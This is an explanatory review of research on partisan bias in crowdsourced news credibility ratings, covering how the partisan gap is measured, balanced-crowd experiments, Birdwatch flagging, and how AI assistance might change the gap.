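# Partisan bias in crowdsourced ratings of news credibility, and whether AI assistance changes its size

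## How crowds rate news credibility and how partisan bias is measured

Crowdsourced credibility rating means asking many laypeople how accurate or trustworthy a piece of news is and combining their answers into one score. The raters are usually crowd workers, who do small paid tasks through online marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. Each rater's score for an item is a credibility rating.

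In the United States, where much of the research comes from, liberals and conservatives often rate the same item differently. This difference, called the partisan gap, affects whether a platform can rely on crowd ratings. AI assistance may change the gap, since raters can now see a machine's verdict or summary before giving their own rating. Whether it does depends partly on how researchers measure the gap, because the usual measures can give different results for the same data.

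### The rating task

Social media companies took an interest in crowds because professional fact-checkers are few and slow. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, add that the shortage may even help unchecked falsehoods, since readers can take the absence of a warning as a sign that someone has verified the story. The other reason is distrust of fact-checkers. Allen and colleagues cite a finding from Poynter, a journalism institute, that 70% of Republicans and half of all Americans think fact-checkers are biased. A platform can answer the charge of liberal bias in advance by using a balanced crowd, which has equal numbers of raters from each political side or gives the sides equal weight.

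For *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021) recruited raters through a paid qualification job on Mechanical Turk. Workers rated a sample article, took a quiz on the instructions (with two attempts), and then had to answer at least two of four political knowledge questions correctly. They also reported their party and ideology on two seven-point scales. The researchers classified those who leaned both liberal and Democratic as liberals, those who leaned both conservative and Republican as conservatives, and everyone else as moderates. In the plainest version of the task, 1,530 people started the qualification job, 623 qualified, and 404 rated at least one article.

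The researchers then posted 368 articles over two weeks. The first eighteen liberals, eighteen moderates and eighteen conservatives to claim each job opened the link and rated how misleading the article was, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (false or extremely misleading). The researchers asked separately how harmful it would be if people were misinformed about the topic, so that workers would still report an article as misleading when its subject was trivial. Workers earned 50 cents per rating, and an article's last rating usually arrived within about eighteen hours. Each article's score is the mean of its ratings.

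Allen and colleagues used a faster and cheaper task. Each of their 1,128 workers saw only the headline and lede (the opening sentence) of twenty articles and answered seven questions about each article, including whether it was true, reliable and unbiased. The answers were so closely correlated that the researchers averaged them into one rating. A worker took about 36 seconds per article, so ten people's ratings of an article cost roughly 90 cents. To form a balanced crowd, the researchers drew equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans at random from the people who had rated the article. They counted anyone who leaned even slightly towards a party as a member of it, so they had no category for moderates. Such choices affect the partisan gap, because a group that includes weak partisans will probably look less partisan than one that leaves them out.

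Platforms can use the score in different ways. Allen and colleagues favour including it in the ranking of posts, so that the lower an article's rating, the further down it appears. Facebook's Community Review programme, as Resnick and colleagues describe it, used paid workers to select content for professional fact-checkers to examine, a task that tolerates more error. Resnick and colleagues prefer a slower use, in which crowds act as juries for appeals against a platform's decisions.

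### Outlets, articles, headlines, claims and notes

Experiments on news credibility have asked people to rate quite different things. Pennycook and Rand (2019), in *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality*, asked people to rate each of 60 outlets as a whole. In one of their surveys, according to MIT News' *Want to squelch fake news?*, Democrats gave mainstream outlets an average trust rating of 2.9 out of 5, and Republicans gave them 2.3. Republicans gave Fox News 3.2, and Democrats gave it 2.4. Both parties gave hyperpartisan websites 1.8. The partisan gap therefore varied with the kind of outlet, from 0.6 points for mainstream outlets to 0.8 in the opposite direction for Fox News and zero for hyperpartisan websites.

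An outlet's rating is also only a rough guide to any one of its stories. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) point out in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* that low-quality sites often reprint accurate copy from agencies such as the Associated Press, and that sites with high standards can still run slanted pieces. People distrust outlets they have never heard of, so outlet ratings penalise small, careful publications in a way that article ratings might not.

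Crowds can rate articles, headlines, single claims or notes, and ratings of one cannot substitute for ratings of another without evidence that the two are correlated. Bhuiyan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment*, allowed ten to fifteen minutes for each of 50 articles on climate science. A headline takes seconds to rate and is what most social media users see, but it can be sensational when the article is sober, or accurate when the article is misleading. A rater can, in principle, look up a single claim, whereas an article can mislead without asserting anything false, for instance by posing a question that invites the wrong inference. On Community Notes (formerly Birdwatch), the system on X in which users write and rate notes that add context to posts, raters judge the note and not the post. A liberal who rates a note as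 unhelpful may think the post is true, or may think it false and the note badly written.

The choice of items within a category matters as much. *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* reports experiments on sixteen headlines that the researchers picked from 225 because Democrats and Republicans had disagreed about them in a pre-test. This selection makes sense for testing whether something shrinks the partisan gap, but it makes the starting gap weak evidence about news in general. Clemm von Hohenberg (2023), in *Truth and Bias, Left and Right*, instead sampled 80 items at random from Google News and the archives of three fact-checking sites. He also reanalysed an earlier 24-headline experiment 500 times, each time dropping eight headlines at random while keeping the balance of true and false and of left and right. The original finding, that Clinton supporters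 told true from false better than Trump supporters did, was statistically significant in only 49.2% of the reduced sets.

### Measures of the partisan gap

The simplest measure is the difference in means, which is liberals' average rating of an article or set of articles minus conservatives' average rating.

Another measure is the mean rating of congruent items, which favour the rater's own political side, minus the mean rating of incongruent items, which favour the other side. A pro-Republican headline is congruent for a Republican rater and incongruent for a Democrat. Researchers usually establish each item's slant beforehand. Clemm von Hohenberg, for example, had a separate, politically balanced group mark each item from −2 (liberal) to 2 (conservative). In *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025), participants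 gave congruent news an average accuracy rating of 4.27 and incongruent news 3.00, a gap of 1.27 points.

The last common measure is the correlation, across articles, between the mean liberal rating and the mean conservative rating. A value of 1 means that the pairs of means lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. In the plain task that Resnick and colleagues ran, the correlation was 0.82.

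A hypothetical example shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose liberals and conservatives rate the credibility of four articles, two sound and two poor, on a scale from 1 (least credible) to 7 (most credible). In the first scenario, conservatives rate every article one point lower than liberals do. In the second, each group rates articles from its own side one point higher than comparable articles from the other side.

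| | Harsher conservatives: liberal mean | Harsher conservatives: conservative mean | Own-side favour: liberal mean | Own-side favour: conservative mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound article, liberal slant | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Poor article, liberal slant | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Sound article, conservative slant | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Poor article, conservative slant | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

When conservatives rate more harshly, the overall means differ by one point, but the correlation is exactly 1 because subtracting a constant from every score in a column doesn't change the correlation. The congruent-minus-incongruent gap is zero because conservatives are as hard on their own side's articles as on the other's. When raters instead favour their own side, the overall means are equal, at 4 each, but the congruent-minus-incongruent gap is one point and the correlation falls to 0.8.

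The correlation also depends on how much the articles vary in quality. Suppose the sound articles in the own-side world were better and the poor ones worse, so that liberals' scores were 7, 2, 6, 1 and conservatives' were 6, 1, 7, 2. Each side still favours its own by exactly one point, but the correlation rises to 0.92. A researcher who adds some obvious hoaxes will therefore get a higher correlation even if partisan bias stays the same. This is a reason to be careful when comparing correlations across studies that used different articles. Comparisons within one study, on one set of articles, are safer.

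Where raters answer only "true" or "false", there are no means on a long scale to subtract, and some researchers turn to signal detection theory, a method for separating the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to say yes. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, gave 80 political headlines to 274 Democrats and Republicans on Prolific. They computed the hit rate H (the share of true headlines that a person judged true) and the false-alarm rate FA (the share of false headlines that the person judged true), and converted both into z-scores, which are positions on a normal curve. Then:

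Truth sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

Acceptance threshold: c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(FA)]

A person with a high threshold is reluctant to accept any headline. The partisan gap is the threshold for incongruent headlines minus the threshold for congruent ones, and it averaged 0.66 in the sample. A positive gap means that people more readily accept headlines that fit their politics.

### Discernment is a separate quantity

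Truth sensitivity is one version of what most researchers call discernment, which is how much higher a person rates true or reliable items than false or unreliable ones. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, give the usual formula:

Discernment = mean rating of true items − mean rating of false items

They insist on including true items because a warning that makes people doubt everything will lower belief in false news, and so look like a success, without making anyone better at telling true news from false.

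A person can be both discerning and partisan. Someone who rates true congruent news 7, false congruent news 4, true incongruent news 5 and false incongruent news 2 has a discernment of three points and a partisan gap of two. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, found a similar pattern when they pooled 67 experimental articles with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. In the 31 samples with varied political slant, congruence made no statistically significant difference to discernment but a large difference to scepticism, which is how far people underrate true news compared with how far they overrate false news. Participants were more sceptical of incongruent items by 0.78 standard deviations. Clemm von Hohenberg found that conservatives were less discerning but liberals were more swayed by congruence, although both differences were modest and tended to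 disappear when he balanced the slant of the items.

### What a group's offset can and cannot reveal

Resnick and colleagues offer a simple model of where a rating comes from:

Judgment = Truth + GroupOffset + RaterNoise

Truth is the article's correct score, which nobody observes. RaterNoise is whatever makes one rater differ from others in the same group, such as fatigue, distraction or personal quirks. GroupOffset is the distance between Truth and the average score the group would give if every member rated the article. It can differ between articles.

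Averaging removes noise. In the version of their task where workers looked for evidence before rating, two random workers' scores correlated at only 0.47, but the averages of two random groups of eighteen correlated at 0.94. Averaging does nothing to an offset that everyone in the group shares. When the researchers compared eighteen liberals with eighteen conservatives in that same version, the correlation was 0.88, and the shortfall from 0.94 is the trace of offsets that differ between the sides. (The fair yardstick for partisan agreement is therefore 0.94 and not 1, since even politically mixed groups of that size do not agree perfectly.)

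With noise averaged away, two lines of algebra follow:

Liberal mean − conservative mean = liberal offset − conservative offset

Balanced crowd's mean = Truth + (liberal offset + conservative offset) ÷ 2

Truth cancels out of the first line, so researchers can measure a partisan gap without knowing whether the article is accurate. For the same reason, the gap doesn't show which side is wrong. In the harsher-conservatives example, the sound articles might deserve a 6, as liberals rated them, or a 5, as conservatives did. The second line shows that a balanced crowd's average rating matches the truth only when the two sides' offsets cancel, as +0.5 and −0.5 do. With offsets of +0.2 and −1.0, the average is 0.4 too low, however many raters the crowd has.

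The offset can come from unequal knowledge as well as from bias. Suppose an article misstates what a tax bill does. Only people whose usual news sources covered the bill will spot the error. If coverage of the bill divides along party lines, so will the ratings, even if no rater favours a party.

Researchers can score the crowd against an expert benchmark, meaning ratings by journalists or professional fact-checkers. But experts may have an offset of their own, so this method measures only the difference between each partisan group's offset and the experts' offset. In the study by Resnick and colleagues, liberal workers agreed with the journalists more closely than conservative workers did. The liberals may have known more about the stories, or they may have shared the journalists' politics. The researchers say they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

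Experts also disagree with one another, so there is no single expert view to compare crowds with. The three fact-checkers whom Allen and colleagues hired had an average correlation of 0.62 with one another, and 0.56 on political articles. Bhuiyan and colleagues compared crowds with three journalists and three climate scientists. The ratings of fifteen lay raters correlated with the journalists' at about 0.87 but with the scientists' at only about 0.72. In explaining their ratings, the journalists emphasized the publication's reputation, while the scientists emphasized the evidence in the text. Raters who were not Democrats differed more from both groups of experts. Because they differed from scientists as well as journalists, on a subject where scientists largely agree, it is harder to attribute the whole difference to journalists' politics. However, the study included only six experts, and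 this result doesn't show whether the raters who differed knew less about climate science or resisted what they knew.

### AI assistance and the interaction effect

AI assistance can take several forms. A system may attach a label such as "false" to an item, give it a numerical score, explain a verdict in a paragraph, or summarise the evidence and leave the verdict to the rater. It may converse with the rater, who can ask questions and raise objections. It may also draft a note, and people then rate the note itself.

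Any of these can change ratings without changing the partisan gap. Suppose hypothetical raters, unaided, give congruent items 6.0 and incongruent items 5.0. If AI assistance raises both ratings by half a point, to 6.5 and 5.5, the gap is still one point. If the ratings instead become 6.0 and 5.6, the average rises by only 0.3 points, but the gap shrinks from 1.0 to 0.4.

The interaction effect is the change in the gap:

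Interaction effect = (congruent − incongruent, with AI) − (congruent − incongruent, without AI)

The interaction effect is (6.5 − 5.5) − (6.0 − 5.0) = 0 for the raters whose ratings of congruent and incongruent items changed by the same amount, and (6.0 − 5.6) − (6.0 − 5.0) = −0.6 for the others. If congruent items had the higher ratings to begin with, a negative number means that the gap narrowed and a positive number means that it widened. Guay and colleagues describe the same difference between differences for true and false items, which the formula here replaces with congruent and incongruent ones. Researchers estimate the effect with a regression that has one term for congruence, one for assistance and one for the two combined. The coefficient on the combined term is the interaction effect.

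*Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* provides ratings that can be used to calculate the interaction effect, or the change in the gap between congruent and incongruent news, though the help was attributed to a partisan fact-checker rather than an AI. Without a fact-checker, congruent news scored 4.82 and incongruent news 3.12, a gap of 1.70. With a fact-checker from the participant's own side, the scores were 3.93 and 3.12, so the gap was 0.81 and the interaction effect −0.89. With a fact-checker from the other side, they were 4.08 and 2.77, a gap of 1.31 and an interaction effect of −0.39. In both cases the gap narrowed because participants rated congruent news lower, not because they rated incongruent news higher. The interaction effect could be the same either way, so studies need to report the separate ratings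 too.

The ends of the rating scale can also make partisan bias appear to shrink when it hasn't. If politically congruent items are already rated 6.8 out of 7, assistance that would raise every rating by half a point can raise theirs by only 0.2, so the gap between congruent and incongruent items narrows by 0.3.

The effect of AI assistance on partisan bias is harder to measure when raters choose whether to use it. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), some participants could choose whether to see a language model's verdict on each headline. For true headlines about which the model was unsure, political incongruence lowered belief by nearly the same amount among those who looked (a coefficient of −0.086) and those who did not (−0.097). This looks like an interaction effect close to zero, but people who choose to see the verdict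 may differ from those who decline, and that difference could hide an effect of the verdict or be mistaken for one. Estimating how assistance changes the partisan gap requires randomly assigning raters to receive it.

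## The case that a politically balanced crowd can be trusted

Partisan raters can still produce useful ratings if they agree about which news sources are less credible. A Republican who distrusts CNN may distrust a fake news site even more. If a Democrat feels the same way about Fox News, the average of their ratings will put both broadcasters above the fake site. Defenders of balanced crowds add that much of the remaining bias should cancel out when a platform averages the two sides.

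### Trust in 60 outlets

Pennycook and Rand surveyed 1,010 people on Mechanical Turk and 970 through Lucid, a company that supplies survey respondents. The survey covered 60 outlets, about a third of them mainstream. The others were hyperpartisan websites such as Breitbart and Daily Kos, which cover real events misleadingly, and fake news sites, which mostly invent their stories.

Democrats and Republicans both rated mainstream outlets well above fake news sites, according to MIT News. Democrats gave mainstream outlets an average trust score of 2.9 out of 5 and fake news sites 1.9. The gap was smaller among Republicans, at 2.3 to 1.7, because they trusted mainstream outlets less. If each party's ratings count equally, mainstream outlets average 2.6 and fake news sites 1.8.

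The pattern also held for individual outlets. In the equally weighted ratings, every mainstream outlet scored higher than every hyperpartisan and fake site in both surveys, with one exception in the first. Columbia Journalism Review's *New study finds trust in traditional media (mostly) transcends partisanship* (2019) gives some of the scores, rescaled to 0–1. Republicans gave CNN 0.34 and Breitbart 0.27, while Democrats gave Fox News 0.34 and the liberal site Crooks and Liars 0.19.

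Eight professional fact-checkers rated the same outlets, and their ratings correlated with the balanced crowd's at 0.90. The correlation is high largely because both groups gave very low ratings to hyperpartisan and fake sites, as Pennycook and Rand explain in a passage that Nieman Lab quotes. Among mainstream outlets alone, the two groups disagreed much more. Fox News, for instance, has a balanced score of 2.8, above the mainstream average of 2.6, because Republicans trust it far more than its rivals. The crowd's ratings are therefore better suited to demoting bad sites than to choosing among respectable ones, and Pennycook and Rand propose roughly that use.

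The crowd also benefited from not knowing most of the hyperpartisan and fake sites, because people tend to distrust names they don't know. Only about 15% of respondents recognised the hyperpartisan sites and 9% the fake ones. Republicans who knew the hyperpartisan sites gave them 0.45 on the rescaled measure, against 0.40 for mainstream outlets. Democrats who knew them gave them 0.38, against 0.57. When the two parties are weighted equally, the mainstream lead among these raters is only 0.07, compared with about 0.20 in the full sample. This evidence suggests that Facebook's 2018 plan to count only the ratings of people familiar with an outlet would have been a mistake.

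If unfamiliarity partly explains this result, it may not last. Pew Research Center's *The Political Gap in Americans’ News Sources* (2025) lists Breitbart, Newsmax and The Daily Wire among the sources that Republicans use and trust more than Democrats do. Pew counted how many people trust each source instead of averaging scores, so its figures can't be compared directly with the earlier ones. Still, the two parties' identical ratings of hyperpartisan sites in the earlier surveys are weak evidence of how they would rate such sites now.

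### What averaging cancels

Suppose equal numbers of liberals and conservatives rate the credibility of an article that deserves a score of 3 out of 7. Their errors could combine in several ways.

| Errors | Liberal mean | Conservative mean | Balanced mean | Difference between the sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal and opposite | 4.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Opposite but unequal | 4.0 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
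| Shared | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

In the table, the balanced mean is exactly right where the two sides disagree most and furthest from the truth where they don't disagree at all. If liberals and conservatives all believe the same hoax, their ratings will show no partisan gap despite being wrong. The panel also needs equal numbers from each side. If 60% of the raters in the first row were liberals, the average would be 3.2.

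An error in the average matters less if a platform only wants to rank articles. A crowd that overrates everything by 0.3 points still puts everything in the right order. What matters is whether the error differs between articles:

Crowd's score for A − crowd's score for B = (Truth for A − Truth for B) + (error for A − error for B)

Here "error" means the average of the liberal and conservative offsets. If article A deserves a 5 and article B a 4, the crowd ranks B above A only when its error for B exceeds its error for A by more than a point. A balanced crowd can therefore separate very good articles from very bad ones even when bias is quite lopsided, but it may misrank articles of similar quality.

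This seems to explain the outlet surveys better than cancellation does. Allen and colleagues expected partisans to distort their ratings symmetrically, so that the bias would cancel in a balanced crowd. But in the second outlet survey, according to Columbia Journalism Review, Republicans' trust scores fell well below the fact-checkers' while Democrats' did not. If the fact-checkers were right, the Democrats made little error that could offset the Republicans' error, and about half of the Republicans' error remained in the balanced average. The ranking still held because both parties trusted the fake sites even less.

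### Articles flagged by Facebook

Single articles are a harder test than outlets, since a rater can't rely on the publisher's general reputation. For their experiment, Allen and colleagues got 796 links from Facebook, whose software had favoured posts that were widely shared, likely to be false or misleading, or about civic or health topics. They removed dead links and articles with no factual claim in the headline or opening sentence, then chose 207 of the rest at random.

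The three fact-checkers read each article in full and researched its central claim. Half of the crowd workers saw the publisher's web address along with the headline and opening sentence. The researchers grouped the workers' ratings into balanced panels of 2 to 26 people, and drew panels of each size 1,000 times so that the results wouldn't depend on one particular selection of workers.

Eight raters who could see the publisher were enough to reach a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average rating, not significantly below the correlation of 0.62 among the fact-checkers themselves. With 22 raters, the correlation reached 0.66, significantly above 0.62. The crowd did about as well on political articles as on others, even though the fact-checkers agreed with one another less about politics (0.56, against 0.69 for other articles).

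The comparison is generous to the crowd, however. The 0.66 is a correlation with the average of three fact-checkers, whereas the 0.62 is between one fact-checker and another. An average is less noisy than its parts, so almost anything will correlate with it more highly. If the three fact-checkers' ratings were about equally spread out, a correlation of 0.66 with their average implies one of about 0.57 with a typical member of the trio:

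0.66 × √[(1 + 2 × 0.62) ÷ 3] ≈ 0.57

So the crowd probably did almost as well as a single fact-checker, which is still a good result for people who spent about half a minute on each article and did no research.

The researchers also tested whether the ratings could separate articles that most fact-checkers called true from the rest. Given one article of each kind, a panel of 26 would rate the true one higher 86% of the time. The figure was 90% to 92% for articles on which the fact-checkers agreed unanimously and 74% to 78% for the others. Some of the crowd's apparent errors may therefore come from articles with no clear right answer.

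Although Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did, a panel of 26 Democrats did not do significantly better than a balanced panel of the same size. Democrats alone did need roughly half as many raters to match the fact-checkers' agreement with one another. But at about nine cents a rating, a platform could easily afford the extra raters for a balanced panel, which would give it a much better answer to the charge of bias.

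Facebook chose the pool of articles, and the researchers could not audit how. They acknowledge that the company might have sent them easy articles to make crowdsourcing look good. To check, they repeated the analysis on headlines from an earlier academic study. The crowd did substantially better on those, so Facebook's selection was at least harder than the earlier study's.

### Fresh articles from unreliable sites

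Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Moderating with the Mob*. Each day they took the most popular article of the previous 24 hours from each of three groups of low-quality sites: left-leaning, right-leaning, and without a clear slant. About 90 American adults and a group of professional fact-checkers judged each article within 72 hours of its publication. The study covered 135 articles and collected 12,883 lay evaluations.

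The researchers treated the fact-checkers' most common verdict as correct. A single fact-checker matched the others' most common verdict 72.8% of the time. Crowds that decided by their own most common answer were correct less than 63% of the time, whether drawn at random or balanced by ideology. Crowds made up only of people with high political knowledge reached 64%. Since balancing didn't lift the crowd past 63%, unequal numbers of liberals and conservatives were probably not its main weakness.

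*A Modest Ox* (2021), an article by the same team for Tech Policy Press, compares their work with that of Allen and colleagues. The choice of articles may explain much of the disagreement. The team's articles all came from low-quality sites, while those used by Allen and colleagues, which Facebook selected, included some from mainstream publishers. In preliminary work, the team had found that people judge mainstream stories considerably more accurately. A crowd that merely distrusts low-quality sites would do well on a mix of publishers, but that distrust helps little when every site is low-quality and some of the stories are true.

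Timing probably mattered as well. Many of the Facebook articles were months or years old, so the facts were better established and workers might already have heard them. Godel's raters often saw a story before any news outlet or fact-checking organisation had examined it. They also read the full article, not just its headline and opening sentence, and a well-written false article could persuade someone who would have dismissed the headline.

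The two teams also scored their crowds differently. Allen and colleagues mostly tested whether the crowd ranked articles in the right order. When they required a true-or-not verdict, they first used other articles to find the best cut-off score. With that cut-off, the crowd was right about 74.2% of the articles that divided the fact-checkers and 82.6% of the unanimous ones. The cut-off was slightly above the middle of the scale, possibly because raters of both parties were a little too generous. A stricter cut-off can correct a shared error like that, but balancing the crowd can't.

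A most-common-answer rule makes no such correction. It also discards information that an average keeps, such as whether a rater thought an article slightly misleading or wholly false. Godel and colleagues tried to recover some of that information with machine learning. Most of their models did no better than the simple rules, but two reached 68%, compared with 69.4% for a fact-checker on the same articles. One of the two used 25 ordinary people, which is more practical than the other's requirement of 10 people with high political knowledge.

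So the two experiments contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. A balanced crowd seems able to rank a mixed collection of older articles, but less able to judge whether a popular new story from a dubious site is false. The second task is closer to what platforms most need, because stories on social media spread and fade within days. The crowd's shortfall on that task may be even larger than the figures imply, since Godel's fact-checkers relied on internet research and did not telephone sources as they might in their usual work. Resnick and colleagues put articles from both experiments through the same rating task.

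### How much the task itself matters

Poor results can also come from tired or confused workers. In *Crowdsourced Fact-checking*, La Barbera, Maddalena and colleagues (2024) revisited two experiments, by Soprano and colleagues and by Draws and colleagues, in which workers judged politicians' statements. Each worker had to give nine ratings for each of 11 statements and answer several questionnaires. When reduced to true or false, the crowd's ratings were right 57.1% and 58.0% of the time, little better than chance.

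La Barbera and colleagues recruited 200 workers on Prolific instead of Mechanical Turk. They cut the number of statements per worker to eight, including two attention checks, and replaced a crowded screen with a sequence of steps in which workers read the statement, searched for evidence and then rated it. They also used 120 new statements from 2022 that PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, had already assessed. Ten workers judged each one. Accuracy rose to 81.7%. Agreement with the experts rose to 0.68, from 0.20 and 0.07 in the earlier experiments, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

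The researchers changed everything at once, so nobody can tell which change helped most, and they say they did not set out to separate the effects. The result also does not rebut Godel and colleagues, because fact-checkers had already dealt with these statements and workers looking for evidence could draw on months of news coverage. The experiment does establish that a weak result may reflect a badly designed job as much as the limits of lay judgment.

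La Barbera and colleagues also broke down accuracy by party. Democrats were right 75.8% of the time, independents 76.1% and Republicans 65.4%, all below the 81.7% for the whole crowd. They take this as confirmation that political diversity matters, but it might only confirm that more raters are better than fewer. Republicans made up 22% of the workers, or about two of the ten who judged a typical statement, and two raters will be less accurate than ten even if all ten share the same politics. Separating the two explanations would require comparing one-party and mixed panels of equal size. Allen and colleagues did this and found that mixed panels were no more accurate than panels of Democrats alone.

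### Balanced, representative and invited crowds

*Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale* (Martel, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a review of this research, concludes that crowd ratings correlate strongly with fact-checkers' ratings across different designs, sets of items and groups of participants. Crowds of about 20 are large enough, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Crowding Out Falsehoods*, for which Martel was interviewed. The review is not an entirely independent check, because three of its four authors also ran the experiment on Facebook's articles and two of them ran the outlet surveys. Its argument about bias is again that Democrats and Republicans flag each other's content symmetrically. The lopsided distrust of mainstream outlets gives some reason to doubt this.

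A platform could also weight its raters to match the population instead of weighting the parties equally. In the United States this makes little difference. Weighting the outlet ratings 56% for Democrats and 44% for Republicans raises mainstream outlets' lead over fake sites from 0.80 points to 0.82.

The choice matters more where one group is much larger than the other. If the majority (80% of the population) overrates a false rumour about a minority by two points and the minority rates it correctly, a crowd that mirrors the population will overrate it by 1.6 points, and one that gives the two groups equal weight will overrate it by 1.0. Allen and colleagues raise this danger, noting that their method benefits from the two American parties being roughly equal in size.

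A final worry is that raters might lie once their answers have consequences. In *Will the crowd game the algorithm?*, Epstein, Pennycook and Rand asked 984 Americans to rate news sites and told half of them that Facebook would receive the overall results, with the aim of showing users more from trusted sites. Telling them this made the ratings slightly more polarised by party, but had no significant effect on how far people rated mainstream outlets above hyperpartisan and fake ones. However, the participants were ordinary survey respondents with no story to promote or suppress, and the researchers chose which sites each one saw.

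That last condition applies to nearly all the favourable evidence. An organised group can't easily take over a panel when the platform decides who joins it and what they rate. Allen and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings extend to a system such as Birdwatch, where participants choose which posts to judge and can coordinate.

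## The case that partisanship distorts crowd fact-checking

Partisan volunteers on Birdwatch, the early version of Community Notes that Twitter launched in January 2021, might write notes mainly to flag their opponents' posts as misleading, and might vote down their opponents' notes. Critics of crowd fact-checking argue that both happen, and that a rule for showing notes that is strict enough to correct for them leaves most misleading posts without a note.

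### Who flags whom

Allen, Martel and Rand (2022), in *Birds of a feather don't fact-check each other*, found that Birdwatch users were more likely to call a tweet misleading if its author was on the other political side, and more likely to call a note unhelpful if its writer was. Context, above all the politics of the people involved, predicted these judgments far better than the content of the tweets and notes did.

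That comparison is striking, but it doesn't mean that users ignored the truth. Whether a tweet is false usually depends on facts outside the tweet, and a statistical model that has only the wording can't look them up. When professional fact-checkers examined 57 of the flagged tweets, at least one of them rated 86% of the tweets as misleading, according to MIT Sloan. (Needing only one fact-checker to agree is a lenient test.)

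Accurate flags can also give a distorted picture. Suppose liberals and conservatives post equal numbers of misleading tweets, and each of 100 volunteers flags a different misleading tweet from the other side. If 60 volunteers are liberal and 40 are conservative, they flag 60 conservative tweets and 40 liberal ones. Every flag is correct, but conservatives appear to post 50% more misleading tweets than liberals.

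Three of the same researchers have since made the best case for the volunteers. In *Harnessing Partisan Motives to Combat Misinformation*, Martel, Allen and colleagues (2024) argue that people flag false posts from the other side both to be accurate and to catch their opponents. Without the second motive, many would do nothing. Of the 4,025 people Twitter admitted to Birdwatch in its first five months, 74% never wrote a note. The more politically extreme half of users flagged 2,549 tweets, and the less extreme half flagged 1,610.

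Two fact-checkers assessed 461 of the flagged tweets, and 79.4% of the notes matched their assessments. The rate was almost the same for the more extreme users (78.9%) and the less extreme ones (79.1%). Excluding the more extreme half would have removed about two-thirds of the correct flags.

But the same data show how one-sided the flagging was. The table covers the flags from users whose politics the researchers could infer.

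| Whose tweet the user flagged | Fact-checkers agreed that it was misleading | Fact-checkers disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Other side's | 67.1% | 16.2% |
| Own side's | 11.8% | 4.8% |

Users placed about five in six of their flags on tweets from the other political side. Those flags were right about 81% of the time, compared with about 71% for flags on tweets from their own side. Partisanship seems to have affected whose tweets people checked more than how carefully they checked them.

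However, the fact-checkers saw only tweets that someone had flagged, so nobody knows how many misleading tweets each side let pass. The researchers also included every tweet with three or more notes. If those tweets were more obviously misleading than the rest, the volunteers' overall accuracy was lower than 79.4%.

Martel and colleagues also ran a survey that avoids the first problem by showing everyone the same items. They showed 2,380 Americans 80 headlines on one page, including equal numbers of true and false political headlines favouring each party. Participants could flag any headline they thought false, but had to write an explanation each time. The odds that they would flag a false headline were about 21% lower when it favoured their own side. Whether a headline was true made a much bigger difference, as the odds of a flag among headlines favouring the other side were about 79% lower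 for true ones than for false ones.

The more politically motivated half of the participants wrote 10,259 flags, and 77% of those were on false headlines. The other half wrote 5,305 flags, and 61.5% of those were on false headlines. The measure of motivation included political knowledge, which would help anyone spot a false headline, but the researchers got similar results using only hostility to the other party or only strength of opinion.

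Partisanship had a modest effect when survey participants worked through a fixed list, but flags were much more one-sided on Birdwatch, where people chose what to flag from whatever they came across. That choice probably explains part of the difference, though Birdwatch's volunteers may also have been more partisan than the survey participants, whom the researchers had told to flag only falsehoods.

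### Paid raters who can't choose

If partisan bias comes largely from raters choosing what to rate, paid crowd workers should show less of it, since they rate whatever the researchers assign. The evidence is mixed. La Barbera, Roitero and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing Truthfulness*, asked crowd workers to judge political statements. According to a summary in Draws, La Barbera and colleagues (2022), *The Effects of Crowd Worker Biases in Fact-Checking Tasks*, they concluded that workers' political background was the main bias affecting how well they judged the statements. Bhuiyan and colleagues' finding that raters who weren't Democrats differed more from both journalists and climate scientists also suggests that political background affects ratings.

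Draws and colleagues began by reanalysing an earlier experiment, in which 200 American workers judged 120 statements about American politics and 60 about Australian politics. They converted all verdicts to a scale of −1 (false), 0 (in between) and 1 (true), and subtracted the experts' verdict from each worker's. Workers overrated the statements' truthfulness by 0.32 on average. Republicans tended to overrate it more than others did, and workers showed a slight tendency to be most generous to statements from their own side. Because nearly everyone was too generous, being less generous to the other side's statements made the average worker's verdicts on them more accurate.

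The researchers registered their hypotheses, then repeated the task with new workers, 302 of whom completed it. This time they found no significant partisan pattern. The test of whether workers' errors depended on the combination of their own party and the statement's party gave F = 1.59 and p = 0.112, and the test of whether errors depended on workers' party alone gave F = 1.43 and p = 0.232. F compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, and p is the probability of a result at least this large if there were no real effect. Both p-values are above the usual cut-off of 0.05 and the stricter 0.007 that the researchers had set because they were testing seven hypotheses.

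Soprano, one of the co-authors, includes a chapter with almost the same title in his doctoral thesis, *In Crowd Veritas* (2023, revised in 2025), but the chapter reports the same null result, not a second one.

The null result is also weaker evidence than it looks. Two of the four parties behind the statements were Australian, and American workers had little reason to favour either. The test looked for any pattern across all the combinations of parties, which makes it less sensitive than a direct comparison of American statements from a worker's own party with those from the other party. Draws and colleagues say they can draw no conclusion about whether workers favour their own party.

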